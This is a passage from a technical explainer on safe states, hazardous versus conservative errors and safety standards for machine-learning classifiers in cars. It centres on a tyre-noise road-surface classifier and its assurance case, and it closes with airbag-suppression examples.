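# Safe states and invalid-output signals for machine-learning classifiers in safety-critical vehicle functions

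## Hazards, safety requirements and safe states

A growing number of functions in road vehicles act on the output of a classifier, which is software that assigns a measurement, such as a camera frame or a short recording of tyre noise, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers fit the classifier's decision rule to recorded examples, a method known as machine learning, and the fitted rule is right for most inputs and wrong for some. If the vehicle brakes, steers or adjusts its suspension because of a wrong classification, people can be injured. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the vehicle does when an input resembles more than one class, or resembles nothing in the training examples. They also have to decide how to signal this to the part of the vehicle that must respond.

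The terms the car industry uses to make such decisions are older than its use of machine learning. Most come from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft revision of Part 8 on 14 October 2026, but the 2018 text applies until the revision is published. That text defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) explain that this definition implies a threshold below which engineers accept the risk, and that a system counts as unsafe only above it.

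### From a hazard to a requirement on the classifier

Work under ISO 26262 starts with an item, the system or group of systems that provides one vehicle-level function. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of an automated driving function that must stop at stop signs. A camera-based component finds and classifies candidate objects in each video frame, and separate decision software chooses what the vehicle does.

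The engineers next look for hazards, which are potential sources of harm caused by the item malfunctioning. Here the hazard is that the vehicle does not brake for a stop sign. A hazardous event is the combination of this hazard and a driving situation, such as a junction with cross traffic. Such an event may not end in a crash. According to the guidelines in Part 10 of the ISO standard, the outcome depends on whether anyone is in harm's way at that moment and whether the people involved can still control what happens.

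The risk assessment rates every hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, the frequency of the driving situation, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability, which ends at C3, is how hard it would be for an average driver to avoid the harm. ISO 26262 has a lookup table that converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives an equivalent rule that is easier to remember. If the three class numbers sum to 10, the level is ASIL D; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. The rows of the table reprinted in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) agree with this rule and show "QM" for every lower sum, meaning that ordinary quality management suffices.

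Hawkins does not rate the hazard, but we can construct a plausible rating. A side collision at a junction can kill (S3), stop signs turn up on most drives (E4), and if nobody is supervising the car, nobody will brake when it fails to (C3). The sum is 10, which gives ASIL D. If an attentive driver can usually brake in time, controllability improves to C2, the sum drops to 9 and the rating drops to ASIL C. The ratings differ even though both cars may use the same classifier with the same error rate, because they apply to the vehicle and the people in and around it.

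An ASIL does not set a permitted misclassification rate, so the developers of a classifier have to get that figure from another source. In Part 1, the vocabulary, ISO defines an ASIL as one of four levels that specify which of the standard's requirements and safety measures apply. D is the most stringent level, and QM is not an ASIL. The guidelines explain that an ASIL mainly concerns protection against design mistakes and that it comes with numerical targets only for random hardware failures.

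Each hazardous event with an ASIL receives at least one safety goal, a top-level requirement on the vehicle. For the stop sign, the goal might be that the vehicle shall not enter a junction controlled by a stop sign without stopping first. The goal has the same ASIL as the event. A functional safety concept then describes what functionality will achieve the goal, and a technical safety concept describes how hardware and software will provide it. In ISO's airbag example, the hazard is that the bag deploys without a crash. The functional concept can call for a redundant check that the vehicle is in a collision. The technical concept can specify two independent accelerometers mounted along different axes, each with its own firing circuit, so that the charge ignites only if both circuits close. For a generic system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, the US road-safety agency NHTSA (2018)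 derived 47 functional safety requirements from 5 safety goals.

These requirements inherit the ASIL of the safety goal they derive from, and engineers allocate them to parts of the system, including the classifier. Under ISO 26262, the classifier's requirements can have a lower ASIL than the safety goal if engineers assign redundant requirements to sufficiently independent elements, a procedure called ASIL decomposition.

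The classifier's numerical share depends on the rest of the vehicle. Hawkins derives it for stop signs, starting from the number of missed signs that the vehicle-level analysis tolerates per 1,000 miles. If that number is *m* and the vehicle is expected to encounter *n* signs in 1,000 miles, the tolerable probability of missing any one sign is *m*/*n*. The camera records each sign many times during the approach, so this probability must still be converted into a requirement on a single output. The system architect decides how many frames with a detection the decision software needs before it commits to stopping. The highest expected speed and the worst expected braking performance determine how far from the sign those detections must occur. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres of the vehicle. A second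 requirement limits false detections of stop signs to about 1% of frames, because a car that stops for no reason risks a rear-end collision.

Both percentages guarantee less than they seem to. A component that recognised nineteen signs in every frame and missed the twentieth in every frame would meet a 95% average, but the car would drive past one stop sign in twenty. At 30 frames per second, a 1% rate of phantom signs is about one every three seconds. The figures make sense only if errors scatter across frames and the decision software averages them out, which is an assumption about both the classifier and the system around it.

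### What a classifier computes, and how it can be wrong

A classifier first reduces the raw measurement to features, which are numbers that describe the input, such as the energy in each frequency band of a sound. Many neural networks also learn their features from the training examples. The fitted rule then turns the features into a score for each class, and a threshold turns the score into an answer. For example, a road-surface classifier with a score *s* for "dry" and a threshold *t* outputs "dry" if *s* ≥ *t* and "not dry" otherwise. Training determines how *s* depends on the input, while the engineers choose *t*.

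Scores often look like probabilities, but ordinary training does not guarantee that answers with a score of 83% are right 83% of the time. Scores can also change sharply between nearly identical inputs. The University of York illustrates this with made-up figures, in which an algorithm might score a patch of a video frame as 83% pedestrian, then score the same object in the next, imperceptibly different frame as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign.

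With two classes there are four possible outcomes. Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, set them out for a classifier that listens to tyre noise and tells the chassis control whether the road is dry:

| | The road is dry | The road is not dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Output "dry"** | Correct: settings for high grip | **Hazardous error**: settings for high grip on a slippery road |
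| **Output "not dry"** | **Conservative error**: cautious settings that the road did not require | Correct: cautious settings |

A hazardous error is a misclassification that can lead to a dangerous action by the vehicle. A conservative error reduces performance or comfort but violates no safety goal. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" do not reliably distinguish the two, because the meaning of each depends on which class is labelled positive. Burton and colleagues treat "dry" as the positive class, so their hazardous error is a false positive. For the stop-sign component, the positive class is "stop sign", so the hazardous error is a false negative, which can lead the vehicle to drive through the junction.

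The two error rates also have different denominators. The hazardous error rate is the share of non-dry roads that the classifier labels "dry", and the conservative error rate is the share of dry roads that it labels "not dry". Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so if most test drives took place in good weather, a classifier can have high accuracy while it mislabels a large share of the wet roads.

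Training cannot reliably reduce either rate to zero. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) concludes that designers of a safety-relevant system have to assume that a learned component will occasionally fail. Testing gives developers an estimate of the component's error rate, but the estimate carries only a statistical guarantee, and even an accurate estimate may differ from the rate a particular vehicle experiences over a finite number of inputs.

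### Broken parts, wrong code and functional insufficiency

A random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, could cause the component in Hawkins's vehicle to output "no stop sign" in front of a stop sign. The semiconductor maker Infineon distinguishes permanent faults from transient ones, which a reset or a fresh write removes. Alpha particles and neutrons that strike a chip are a major source of transient faults.

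A programming mistake can cause the code that prepares the image to pass on an old frame instead of the current one. ISO calls this a systematic fault, a flaw in the design or specification, and it affects every vehicle that runs the software.

The remaining possibility is that the chip and the code both work as intended, but the classifier still misses the sign because fog has reduced the contrast, or because very few training images showed a sign half covered by a branch. This is a functional insufficiency, a limitation of the specification or the performance that can cause a hazard without any fault. Techniques that detect hardware faults do not help here. Error-correcting memory has no errors to correct, and two processors that run the same network on the same foggy frame will produce the same wrong answer.

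Engineers have disagreed about where the border between faults and functional insufficiencies lies. Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that flaws specific to machine learning, such as a bad training set, only raise the rate of incorrect outputs, so ISO 26262's existing failure analysis applies to them. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) placed a component's inability to understand its surroundings outside the standard's scope, and Hawkins likewise treats the trained model's errors as functional insufficiencies. This later view is now the common one, but it leaves some cases in between. A wrongly labelled batch of training images, unlike a frame with too little information in it, has an identifiable cause and can be corrected, much like a software fault.

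The standards' scopes follow these causes fairly closely. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour caused by random hardware faults and systematic faults in hardware and software, and expressly excludes nominal performance. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. The newest, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers all three causes for elements that use AI, though Hawkins notes that it refers developers to ISO 26262 for hardware faults and conventional systematic faults.

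### The safe state and its neighbours

Stolte and colleagues quote the 2018 vocabulary of ISO 26262, which defines a safe state as an "operating mode, in case of a failure, of an item" that is "without an unreasonable level of risk".

An operating mode is a condition of the function as a whole, and the standard gives "system off", "system active" and "degraded operation" as examples. Switching the system off is therefore only one possible safe state. In an example from the standard's vocabulary, two temperature sensors check each other, and the system treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault and switches to a safe state. This check fails if both sensors drift together, because the difference stays under 5 °C and the system keeps running.

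The ISO 26262 definition of a safe state applies "in case of a failure", and under the standard a failure results from a fault. Fog in a camera frame is not a fault, so the definition, read strictly, excludes the situation in which a classifier most needs a fallback. Stolte and colleagues propose a wider definition, a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk", which covers both faults and insufficiencies. It is also consistent with Reschka and Maurer's argument, which they cite, that an automated vehicle must always be in a safe state, with or without a fault. The wider definition is more useful for a function that depends on a classifier, and a wrong or missing answer should count as a failure that the function must handle safely.

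Standards differ on whether a minimal risk condition is the same as a safe state. A vehicle enters a minimal risk condition when it cannot complete a trip, for example by pulling over. The draft of ISO 21448 that Stolte and colleagues examined equated the two, whereas the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them. Stolte and colleagues rightly distinguish them too, because a car can reach its minimal risk condition by stopping in a live motorway lane, where the remaining risk may still be unreasonable. Herold, Liebler and Winner point out that the safe state depends on the driving situation and the type of road, and that this in turn determines how much redundancy a system such as automated steering needs.

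Other terms describe how a system behaves as it moves to a safe state or while it is in one. Authors use these terms loosely, so Stolte and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to define them precisely. For any combination of faults, they ask whether the system can maintain a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether its available performance *p*ₐ reaches the nominal performance *p*ₙ, the level expected of a fault-free system.

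| Behaviour after the fault | Safe state kept | Function provided | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | yes | yes | *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙ | A second steering motor supplies all the torque needed |
| Fail-degraded | yes | yes | *p*ₐ < *p*ₙ | An engine in "limp home" mode allows the trip to continue at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | yes | no | none | Stability control shuts down and lights a warning lamp |
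| Fail-unsafe | no | – | – | Steering fails with no second motor to take over |

Each label in this table applies only to a stated set of faults. For example, the same steering system can be fail-operational if one motor stops and fail-unsafe if both stop.

A degraded mode can itself be the safe state, provided the vehicle can stay in it without unreasonable risk. If the risk is acceptable only for a while, the vehicle is in emergency operation, ISO 26262's term for a mode that keeps the item safe from the reaction to the fault until it reaches a safe state. An example would be driving to the next lay-by with one remaining steering motor. Papers differ in how they use "fail-operational". *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) reserves the term for systems that have no safe state. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*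 (2021) applies it where switching off does not lead straight to safety, with a fallback limited in time and functionality. Stolte and colleagues would call such a fallback degraded.

### How much time there is

A safe state helps only if the vehicle reaches it soon enough. In ISO 26262, the deadline is the fault tolerant time interval, the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism activates. The vehicle must detect the fault and react to it within this interval.

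```
fault           fault            safe state         hazardous event
occurs          detected         reached            possible
  |-- detection --|--- reaction ---|---- margin ----|
  |----- fault handling time ------|
  |--------- fault tolerant time interval ----------|
```

In an invented example, the allowed interval is 500 milliseconds. A check on the classifier's output raises an alarm after five suspicious frames in a row, which takes about 167 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. The message to the chassis controller takes another 20 milliseconds, and the controller needs 200 to change its settings. The total is 387 milliseconds, which is within the interval. If the engineers require ten suspicious frames to reduce false alarms, detection takes 333 milliseconds, the total rises to 553, and the vehicle misses the deadline. Distributing the work across several control units lengthens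 the total further, because each unit adds its own delay. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) presents a central computer as one remedy, though this creates a single point of failure that the designers must cover with redundancy.

Both ends of the interval are harder to determine than the diagram suggests. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, report that engineers can record the moment of a fault definitively but rely on subjective judgement for the onset of the hazardous event. They instead calculate a hazard score from 0 to 100 using distances, relative speeds, accelerations and road conditions. They then inject a fault and measure the time until the score crosses a threshold. The shortest time found for a hazard becomes its interval. This makes the measurement repeatable, although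 someone still has to choose the threshold for each combination of malfunction and situation. With a functional insufficiency, the start of the interval is also hard to determine. When a car drives from dry asphalt onto a damp stretch under trees, for example, no component breaks at a particular instant. The natural choice is to measure from the first wrong output, but in normal driving nothing marks that output as wrong.

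### The safe state belongs to the vehicle function

Stolte and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, describe a safe state as a condition of the controlled object, here the vehicle, and not of the computer that controls it. The common statement that a classifier "goes to a safe state" when it outputs "not dry" or rejects an image is therefore wrong if taken literally, and the mistake has consequences for the design.

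In the taxonomy's steer-by-wire example, two motors, A and B, move the steering rack. When a fault occurs in motor A, a protective mechanism puts that motor into a torque-free condition, and the taxonomy says that motor A has failed safe. Whether the car is safe depends on motor B. If B covers the full torque range the vehicle needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B supplies too little to drive safely, the car is in danger even though motor A failed safe.

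A classifier is in the same position as motor A. It can output a safe default, which is a class whose resulting vehicle response is tolerable whatever the true class is, or an invalid output, which explicitly signals that it has no usable answer for this input. Either may lead the vehicle to a safe state, but only through the receiving function, the part of the vehicle that acts on the output. Hawkins similarly places the safe-state mechanism in the encompassing system, where it can be triggered when the software that prepares the camera images rejects one that is too dark or too noisy. If the decision software instead treats a rejected frame as a frame without any signs in it, the car drives through the junction even though the image check worked and the classifier made no error.

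## A road-surface classifier whose safe answer is "not dry"

Burton and colleagues describe Tyre Noise Recognition (TNR), which classifies the road surface in real time from tyre noise picked up by microphones in the wheel housings. Its output goes to the chassis and powertrain controllers, which adapt to the available grip, for instance by adjusting the suspension or the spoiler. The team, four people from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and three from Porsche, presented the safety work on TNR at the SAFECOMP conference in September 2021.

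Here, a dry road is one with no material between the tyre and the surface. "Not dry" therefore covers water, snow, mud and a layer of leaves, and grip varies widely among these. *Estimation of Road Wetness from a Passenger Car* explains why grip varies even with water alone. Part of the tyre's contact area is still sinking through the water film, and only the part touching the road generates friction. The tread needs more time to sink through deeper water and has less time to do so at higher speed. A controller that receives "not dry" therefore cannot count on dry-road grip, and it cannot determine from that output how much grip is left.

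### From QM to ASIL B

In earlier versions, the vehicle-level function limited the influence of TNR results. With those limits, the hazard analysis found so little remaining risk that TNR received only QM requirements. To get more benefit from TNR, the developers examined what would happen if they relaxed the limits. A wrong "dry" could then lead to a hazardous control action, so TNR received an ASIL B safety requirement not to output "dry" when the road is not dry.

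The limits had been a safety measure, and without them TNR has to provide more of the safety. Burton and colleagues publish neither the limits nor the risk ratings, so a reader cannot tell how much freedom the chassis control gained.

A component that always outputs "not dry" would satisfy the requirement as written. The only reason to output "dry" is better performance. The requirement also doesn't specify a tolerable error rate. The developers could follow the ASIL B guidelines of ISO 26262 for hardware failures and ordinary software errors, but for the classifier's own mistakes they adapted ideas from ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448.

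### How the algorithm decides

The algorithm is adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation (AGLVQ). It compares each new sound with prototypes, which are typical feature values for a class. Training has three steps:

1. Software extracts features from recorded tyre noise, so that each recording becomes a point in a feature space.
2. The training algorithm generates prototypes for both classes and places them as far apart as it can. A distance threshold around the "dry" prototype marks out the region that counts as dry.
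3. A fitted polynomial describes how the "dry" prototype should move with the driving context. The paper does not name the context variables, though speed would be a natural candidate.

During driving, the component extracts the same features from the current sound, uses the polynomial to adapt the "dry" prototype, and measures the distance between these features and the adapted prototype.

The second step builds on a method that Sato and Yamada published in 1995. For each training example, let *d*₊ be the distance to the nearest prototype of its own class and *d*₋ the distance to the nearest prototype of the other class. Their method evaluates

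μ = (*d*₊ − *d*₋) / (*d*₊ + *d*₋),

which is negative when the example lies closer to its own class. Training moves the prototypes so that μ falls across the examples.

The decision while driving uses a different comparison. If *x* is the current feature vector, *w*(*c*) the "dry" prototype adapted to context *c*, and θ the threshold, then

output = "dry" if ‖*x* − *w*(*c*)‖ ≤ θ, and "not dry" otherwise.

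In an invented example with two features, the "dry" prototype is at (4, 3), the "not dry" prototype is at (8, 7), and the threshold is 1.5.

| Current sound | Features | Distance to "dry" | Distance to "not dry" | Answer by nearest prototype | Answer by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dry asphalt | (5, 4) | 1.4 | 4.2 | dry | dry |
| Damp asphalt | (5.5, 4.5) | 2.1 | 3.5 | **dry** | not dry |
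| Slippery surface missing from the training data | (0, 1) | 4.5 | 10.0 | **dry** | not dry |

A rule that picked the nearest prototype would make a hazardous error in each of the last two rows. The threshold prevents both errors because it limits "dry" to a small region and assigns everything else to "not dry". This works whenever the sound is far enough from a dry one, even if the component cannot recognise ambiguity or novelty. The threshold gives no protection if a slippery road sounds so similar to a dry one that its features fall inside the "dry" region.

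### What this choice of algorithm gains and costs

The prototypes have the same form as the features of a real recording, so acoustic experts could check whether the "dry" prototype resembled a recording of a dry road. The engineers also examined the decision region and the polynomial directly and found potential error patterns.

Burton and colleagues also argue that, unlike in a neural network, small changes in the input cannot cause drastic changes in the output. Geometry partly supports this, because the distance to a fixed prototype changes by at most as much as the features move. The damp road in the table lies about 0.6 outside the threshold, so any smaller shift in the features leaves the answer at "not dry". Burton and colleagues used this smoothness to justify fewer field tests for factors such as tread depth. But the guarantee applies to the features and to a fixed context, so measurements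 are still needed to show how far a gust of wind or loose gravel moves the features.

The same simplicity causes the method's acknowledged weaknesses. With only one prototype for the "dry" class, the method generalises poorly. Dry roads that sound unlike the prototype fall outside the threshold, and a larger threshold would admit more of the slippery roads. Adapting to context eased this trade-off somewhat, but not for completely new types of road surface.

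Adaptation also introduced a risk, because in certain situations the polynomial moved the "dry" prototype slightly towards the region of non-dry roads. In the invented example, a shift from (4, 3) to (5, 4) would leave the damp road only 0.7 from the prototype, and the output would change to "dry". This weakness is the most worrying, since the threshold is the main protection against unfamiliar sounds and adaptation moves the region it protects.

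Finally, AGLVQ has no explicit measure of uncertainty. The only indication is the distance to the prototype, which does not fully account for how the features relate to one another. For example, if two features normally rise and fall together, a sample in which one rises and the other falls is unusual even when both values are close to the prototype. The authors therefore proposed adding uncertainty estimates and a run-time check for unfamiliar inputs, but the published case does not rely on either.

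### Measures that hold back a "dry" output

The developers added measures around the algorithm that make TNR less likely to report "dry". If predictions conflict, TNR selects "not dry". It also combines samples from several sensors and sampling steps before it reports "dry", so one misleading sound should not be enough to produce that result.

A delay in reporting "dry" only reduces performance somewhat, but a delay in withdrawing it leaves the car driving on a wet road with dry-road settings. The published description does not specify how quickly TNR withdraws "dry". *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) describes a similar system that detects snow and ice from wheel speeds, torques and accelerations. It smooths its output over the last 30 results and has an expected detection delay of about three seconds,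 in which a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres. If a single "not dry" result were enough to cancel "dry", smoothing would not delay the withdrawal, though the output might switch back and forth more often.

Burton and colleagues note that, because "not dry" leads to a safe state, the designers could also skew the audio signals towards the "not dry" prototype where required. In the example above, a shift of 0.2 would make the classifier label the ordinary dry road "not dry", since that road lies just inside the threshold. A later section covers such biasing in general.

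The same property allowed an invalid output for ambiguous inputs. It is unclear how TNR separates an ambiguous sound from a "not dry" one, because the decision rule in the paper has only two outcomes. The distinction hardly matters for this vehicle function, because the authors expect the chassis control to act conservatively when it receives no value, but it would matter for a receiving function that could not treat "not dry" as safe.

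### Which conditions to test

Before the design, the team carried out a domain analysis, searching systematically for conditions that could make a non-dry road sound dry. ISO/PAS 21448 calls such conditions triggering events. The team identified three main influences on the sound: the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels. They divided each into properties, such as rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions for tyres. All feasible combinations of these properties formed the domain model.

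There were far too many combinations of properties to test. Ten properties with five values each, for example, would produce almost ten million. The experts therefore judged the effect of each property separately. They kept only the smallest and largest tyre sizes, and dropped combinations in which they found no sign that the properties influenced one another.

This reduction is reasonable, but it assumes that a medium-sized tyre behaves no worse than both extremes and that the experts would have noticed an interaction if one existed. The authors accept that the model may be incomplete, and they gave the verification phase four objectives that partly address this:

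- **Confirm the assumptions.** Field data had to show that real operating conditions matched the domain model. The team also had to confirm that signal processing did not map dry and non-dry sounds to similar features, since no classifier could separate them afterwards.
- **Test known triggering events.** These came from the domain analysis and from difficult cases found in field tests.
- **Look for unknown triggering events**, by checking whether the domain model covers enough conditions and all relevant uses.
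- **Check resilience to whatever unknown events remain.** For a sound outside the model, TNR must still give a valid response or no value at all.

The team already had analyses, simulations and tests from the QM version, but these did not match the objectives and left gaps in the argument. The team reused what it could and added more. It analysed the algorithm and its prototypes, and simulated signal noise on synthetic and recorded sounds. It also ran structured tests of the properties in the domain model, and field tests on test tracks and public roads. When a field test produced an anomaly that the domain model could not explain, the team refined the model. Refining it this way is probably the best protection against a missing property, although it depends on driving in the right conditions and noticing the error.

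### The assurance case

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/PAS 21448 specified what evidence would be enough for a learned classifier, so the team wrote an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. They drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a top claim branches into sub-claims and then evidence.

The top claim is that the classifier fulfils its technical requirements, above all that functional insufficiencies do not make it wrongly output "dry". To support this claim, the team argued that they understood the domain well enough to write complete requirements, that AGLVQ could do the task, that the training data covered the critical conditions, and that the trained classifier performed well enough. They also made arguments about changes in the environment and differences between the test vehicles and later vehicle configurations.

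The branch on AGLVQ covers the method's known strengths and weaknesses and gives evidence that the countermeasures work. Where the countermeasures were not enough, the branches on training data and measured performance had to provide the remaining evidence.

Those branches are the hardest to judge from outside. Burton and colleagues measured accuracy, precision, recall and confusion matrices, and used the precision and recall for each class to choose the distance thresholds. One type of acceptance criterion required a certain accuracy for each class on all validation datasets. They publish none of these values, so the rate of hazardous errors remains unknown. They also leave open what statistical performance TNR should have to demonstrate, when testing may stop and how detailed the domain model must be.

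Their published evidence therefore shows how one could argue that such a classifier is safe, but it shows much less about whether this one is safe. The authors call their assurance case convincing but recommend that a qualified third party evaluate it, and they report no such evaluation.

### Is "not dry" harmless on a dry road?

Most of the design depends on the premise, which Burton and colleagues justify only briefly, that a wrong "not dry" is a conservative error.

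Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain* describes a production example of such caution, the Wet Mode introduced with the eighth generation of the 911. When acoustic sensors in the front wheel housings detect a wet road, stability and traction control automatically prepare to intervene earlier and more sensitively, and the display shows a recommendation to select Wet Mode. The car makes further changes only if the driver selects it: it flattens the accelerator response, extends the rear spoiler from 90 km/h and, with all-wheel drive, sends more power to the front axle. Wet Mode does not limit maximum engine power or top speed.

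On a dry road, a false detection would therefore cause a needless warning and somewhat earlier interventions. The premise is plausible for settings like these. Frequent false warnings might still lead drivers to ignore correct ones. Switching settings in the middle of a fast bend also needs separate analysis, because an abrupt switch can destabilize the car even if both settings are safe. The argument for TNR compares the settings but does not cover the switch.

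Burton and colleagues do not identify TNR with Wet Mode, and the two use different sensing principles. Schmiedel's method, described in *Indirekte Schätzung des Fahrbahnnässegrads zur Detektion von gefährlichen Fahrzuständen* and first applied in this 911, estimates wetness from the vibrations that spray causes in the vehicle structure. The defaults are also opposite, since Wet Mode requires positive evidence of water before it departs from the normal settings, while TNR requires positive evidence of a dry road before it allows the more ambitious ones. According to *Water Music*, an article in Porsche's magazine *Christophorus*, the Wet Mode sensors do not respond to sand, dirt and pebbles, whose frequency pattern differs from that of water. Sand on the asphalt therefore leaves Wet Mode inactive, but TNR's definition classes the road as "not dry".

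"Not dry" may not be the safe answer when another function receives the same output. Hariharan and colleagues note that current emergency braking systems assume dry-road friction when they calculate whether a collision is imminent, to avoid false alarms. Suppose such a system used "not dry" to brake earlier. The braking distance is *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and μ, in this formula, the friction coefficient. From 100 km/h it is about 44 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 and 79 metres with 0.5. After a wrong "not dry", the car could begin an emergency stop 35 metres too early, while the driver still had time to steer or brake normally, and the car behind might hit it. The same classifier error would no longer be conservative. Engineers who offer TNR's output to a new function would have to repeat the hazard analysis for both errors.

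### Tyre noise and deep networks

Other developers now tend to use deep neural networks. *Detecting Road Surface Wetness from Audio* (Abdić, Fridman and colleagues, 2015) describes an early example, a recurrent network trained and tested on different roads. It reached an unweighted average recall of 93.2%, which is the mean of the shares of wet and dry samples classified correctly. This average doesn't show the hazardous error rate, because it could result from 93.2% in both classes or from 100% of dry samples and only 86.4% of wet ones. The network also worked in a stationary car, using the sound of passing vehicles. This helps accuracy, but it also means the answer may depend on traffic in another lane.

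Few studies classify roads as dry or wet. The review *Data-driven artificial intelligence applications for tyre-road-noise prediction and road condition monitoring* (Demetgul and Lazarova-Molnar, published online December 2025) lists three that do so with microphones outside the cabin, and only one of them used a recurrent deep network. Many recent projects classify something else. *Rapid Non-Contact Road Surface Inspection Using Tire-Road Coupling Noise and MFCC feature* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses tyre noise to inspect roads. *Tire–Road Friction Estimation and Classification Based on a CNN* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which is closer to chassis control, predicts the friction coefficient as well as the surface type.

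*Embedded Acoustic Intelligence for Automotive Systems* (Rajagopal, Winzell and colleagues, 2025) describes a convolutional network developed at Volvo that distinguishes smooth asphalt, rough asphalt and other surfaces. It needs less than 20 milliseconds per answer on automotive hardware. The underlying experiments are in a thesis by Kohestani and Mehrzad (2025), *Audio Based Road Type Classification Using CNNs and AST*. They had 102 recordings, too few for a separate test set, and reported median accuracies between 81% and 95% for four networks. Rough asphalt made up about 129 of the 160 sound segments in a typical validation set for the convolutional networks, so a program that always answered "rough asphalt" would also reach 81%. The students describe their results as not entirely reliable.

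The thesis also shows why Burton and colleagues wanted to check the signal processing. To save computation, the students reduced the sampling rate for these networks to 3 kHz, which removes all frequencies above 1.5 kHz. Rajagopal and colleagues place the noise of air pumped through the tread grooves between 1 and 4 kHz. A developer who reused this processing for a dry/wet classifier would first have to show that it preserves the sound of a wet road.

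*Road terrain recognition based on tire noise for autonomous vehicle* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the carmaker BYD, reports the highest accuracy, 99.48% on asphalt, cement, grass, mud and sand, or about 19 errors in 3,670 validation samples. The study did not test snow, ice or gravel, and performance on degraded roads was inconsistent. The network converts its scores into five probabilities that always add up to 100% and uses the highest as its confidence. On ice, it would still output one of the five terrains, possibly with high confidence. TNR would answer "not dry" as long as the ice did not sound like a dry road.

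Hariharan and colleagues measured the rate of errors in the hazardous direction, although they used vehicle signals instead of sound. Their convolutional network labelled about 11% of snow and ice samples as "grip", and about 1% of dry and damp samples as "slip". They call this network "more conservative" because it reports "slip" less readily, but for safety that is the opposite of conservative. The hazardous error rate may be higher on new roads, since overlapping samples from the same drives appeared in both the training and the test data. They also left out wet roads, partly because they could not measure the water's depth.

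Several parts of the TNR case would also apply to a deep network. The domain analysis concerns tyres, roads and sound, so it holds for any algorithm that uses the same microphones. Waiting for several agreeing results before reporting "dry" works with any classifier, and so does preferring "not dry" when results conflict. The analysis of the receiving function does not depend on the algorithm either.

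The arguments based on the geometry of AGLVQ do not transfer to an ordinary deep network. Such a network has no bounded region around a "dry" prototype, so its developers would have to add a separate means of rejecting unfamiliar sounds. Experts would also have no prototype to inspect, though they can analyse which inputs influence the network. Hariharan and colleagues did this and found that their network relied heavily on acceleration signals, which may explain why it falsely reported snow when the car accelerated or braked. Such an analysis can expose a fault, but it does not show the boundaries of the region in which the network outputs "dry".

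Without a smooth distance rule, there is also less reason to reduce the number of field tests. Burton and colleagues expect qualitative arguments about robustness to be harder to make for deep networks, so more of the safety case must rest on measured error rates. ISO/PAS 8800 came out after their paper, and Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* aligns its safety arguments with it as well as with the two older standards. For the Volvo classifier, Rajagopal and colleagues leave ISO/PAS 8800 and methods for handling overconfidence to future work.

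## Functions in which no single answer is always safe

To test whether a classifier has a safe default, engineers can draw up a table with the outputs as rows and the true situations as columns, including situations missing from the training data. They then judge the vehicle's response in each cell and look for a row without a hazardous one. For the tyre-noise classifier, the table looks like this:

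| Output | Dry asphalt | Water | Snow | Leaves or mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dry" | tolerable | **hazardous** | **hazardous** | **hazardous** |
| "Not dry" | tolerable | tolerable | tolerable | tolerable |

The function passes because every response in the "not dry" row is tolerable. An output is a safe default when the vehicle's response to it is tolerable for every possible true class. If no output meets this condition, designers can give the vehicle a different response or gather evidence that rules out some classes.

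### Who is in the passenger seat

An airbag must inflate within a few hundredths of a second, with enough force to kill a small child sitting close to it. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 208, the US rule on protecting occupants in a crash, therefore allows manufacturers to use automatic suppression, which turns the passenger airbag off when a small child is in the front seat, as NHTSA explains in a letter interpreting the rule.

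| Output | Small child | Adult | Empty seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag on | **hazardous**: the bag can kill | tolerable | tolerable: a needless repair after a crash |
| Airbag off | tolerable | **hazardous**: no bag in a frontal crash | tolerable |

"Airbag off" is the less dangerous answer, since the seat belt still restrains an adult, but Nissan's recalls show that it is not a safe default. Nissan's *Owner Notification* for its 2014 recall describes software that could classify an adult's seat as empty, and calls this a safety defect. The recall data, titled *Air bag may not detect passenger in seat*, list 989,701 affected vehicles. A recall in April 2016 covered 3,296,947 vehicles that could classify an adult as a child or an occupied seat as empty, according to *Passenger Air Bag May Not Deploy Due to OCS Error*.

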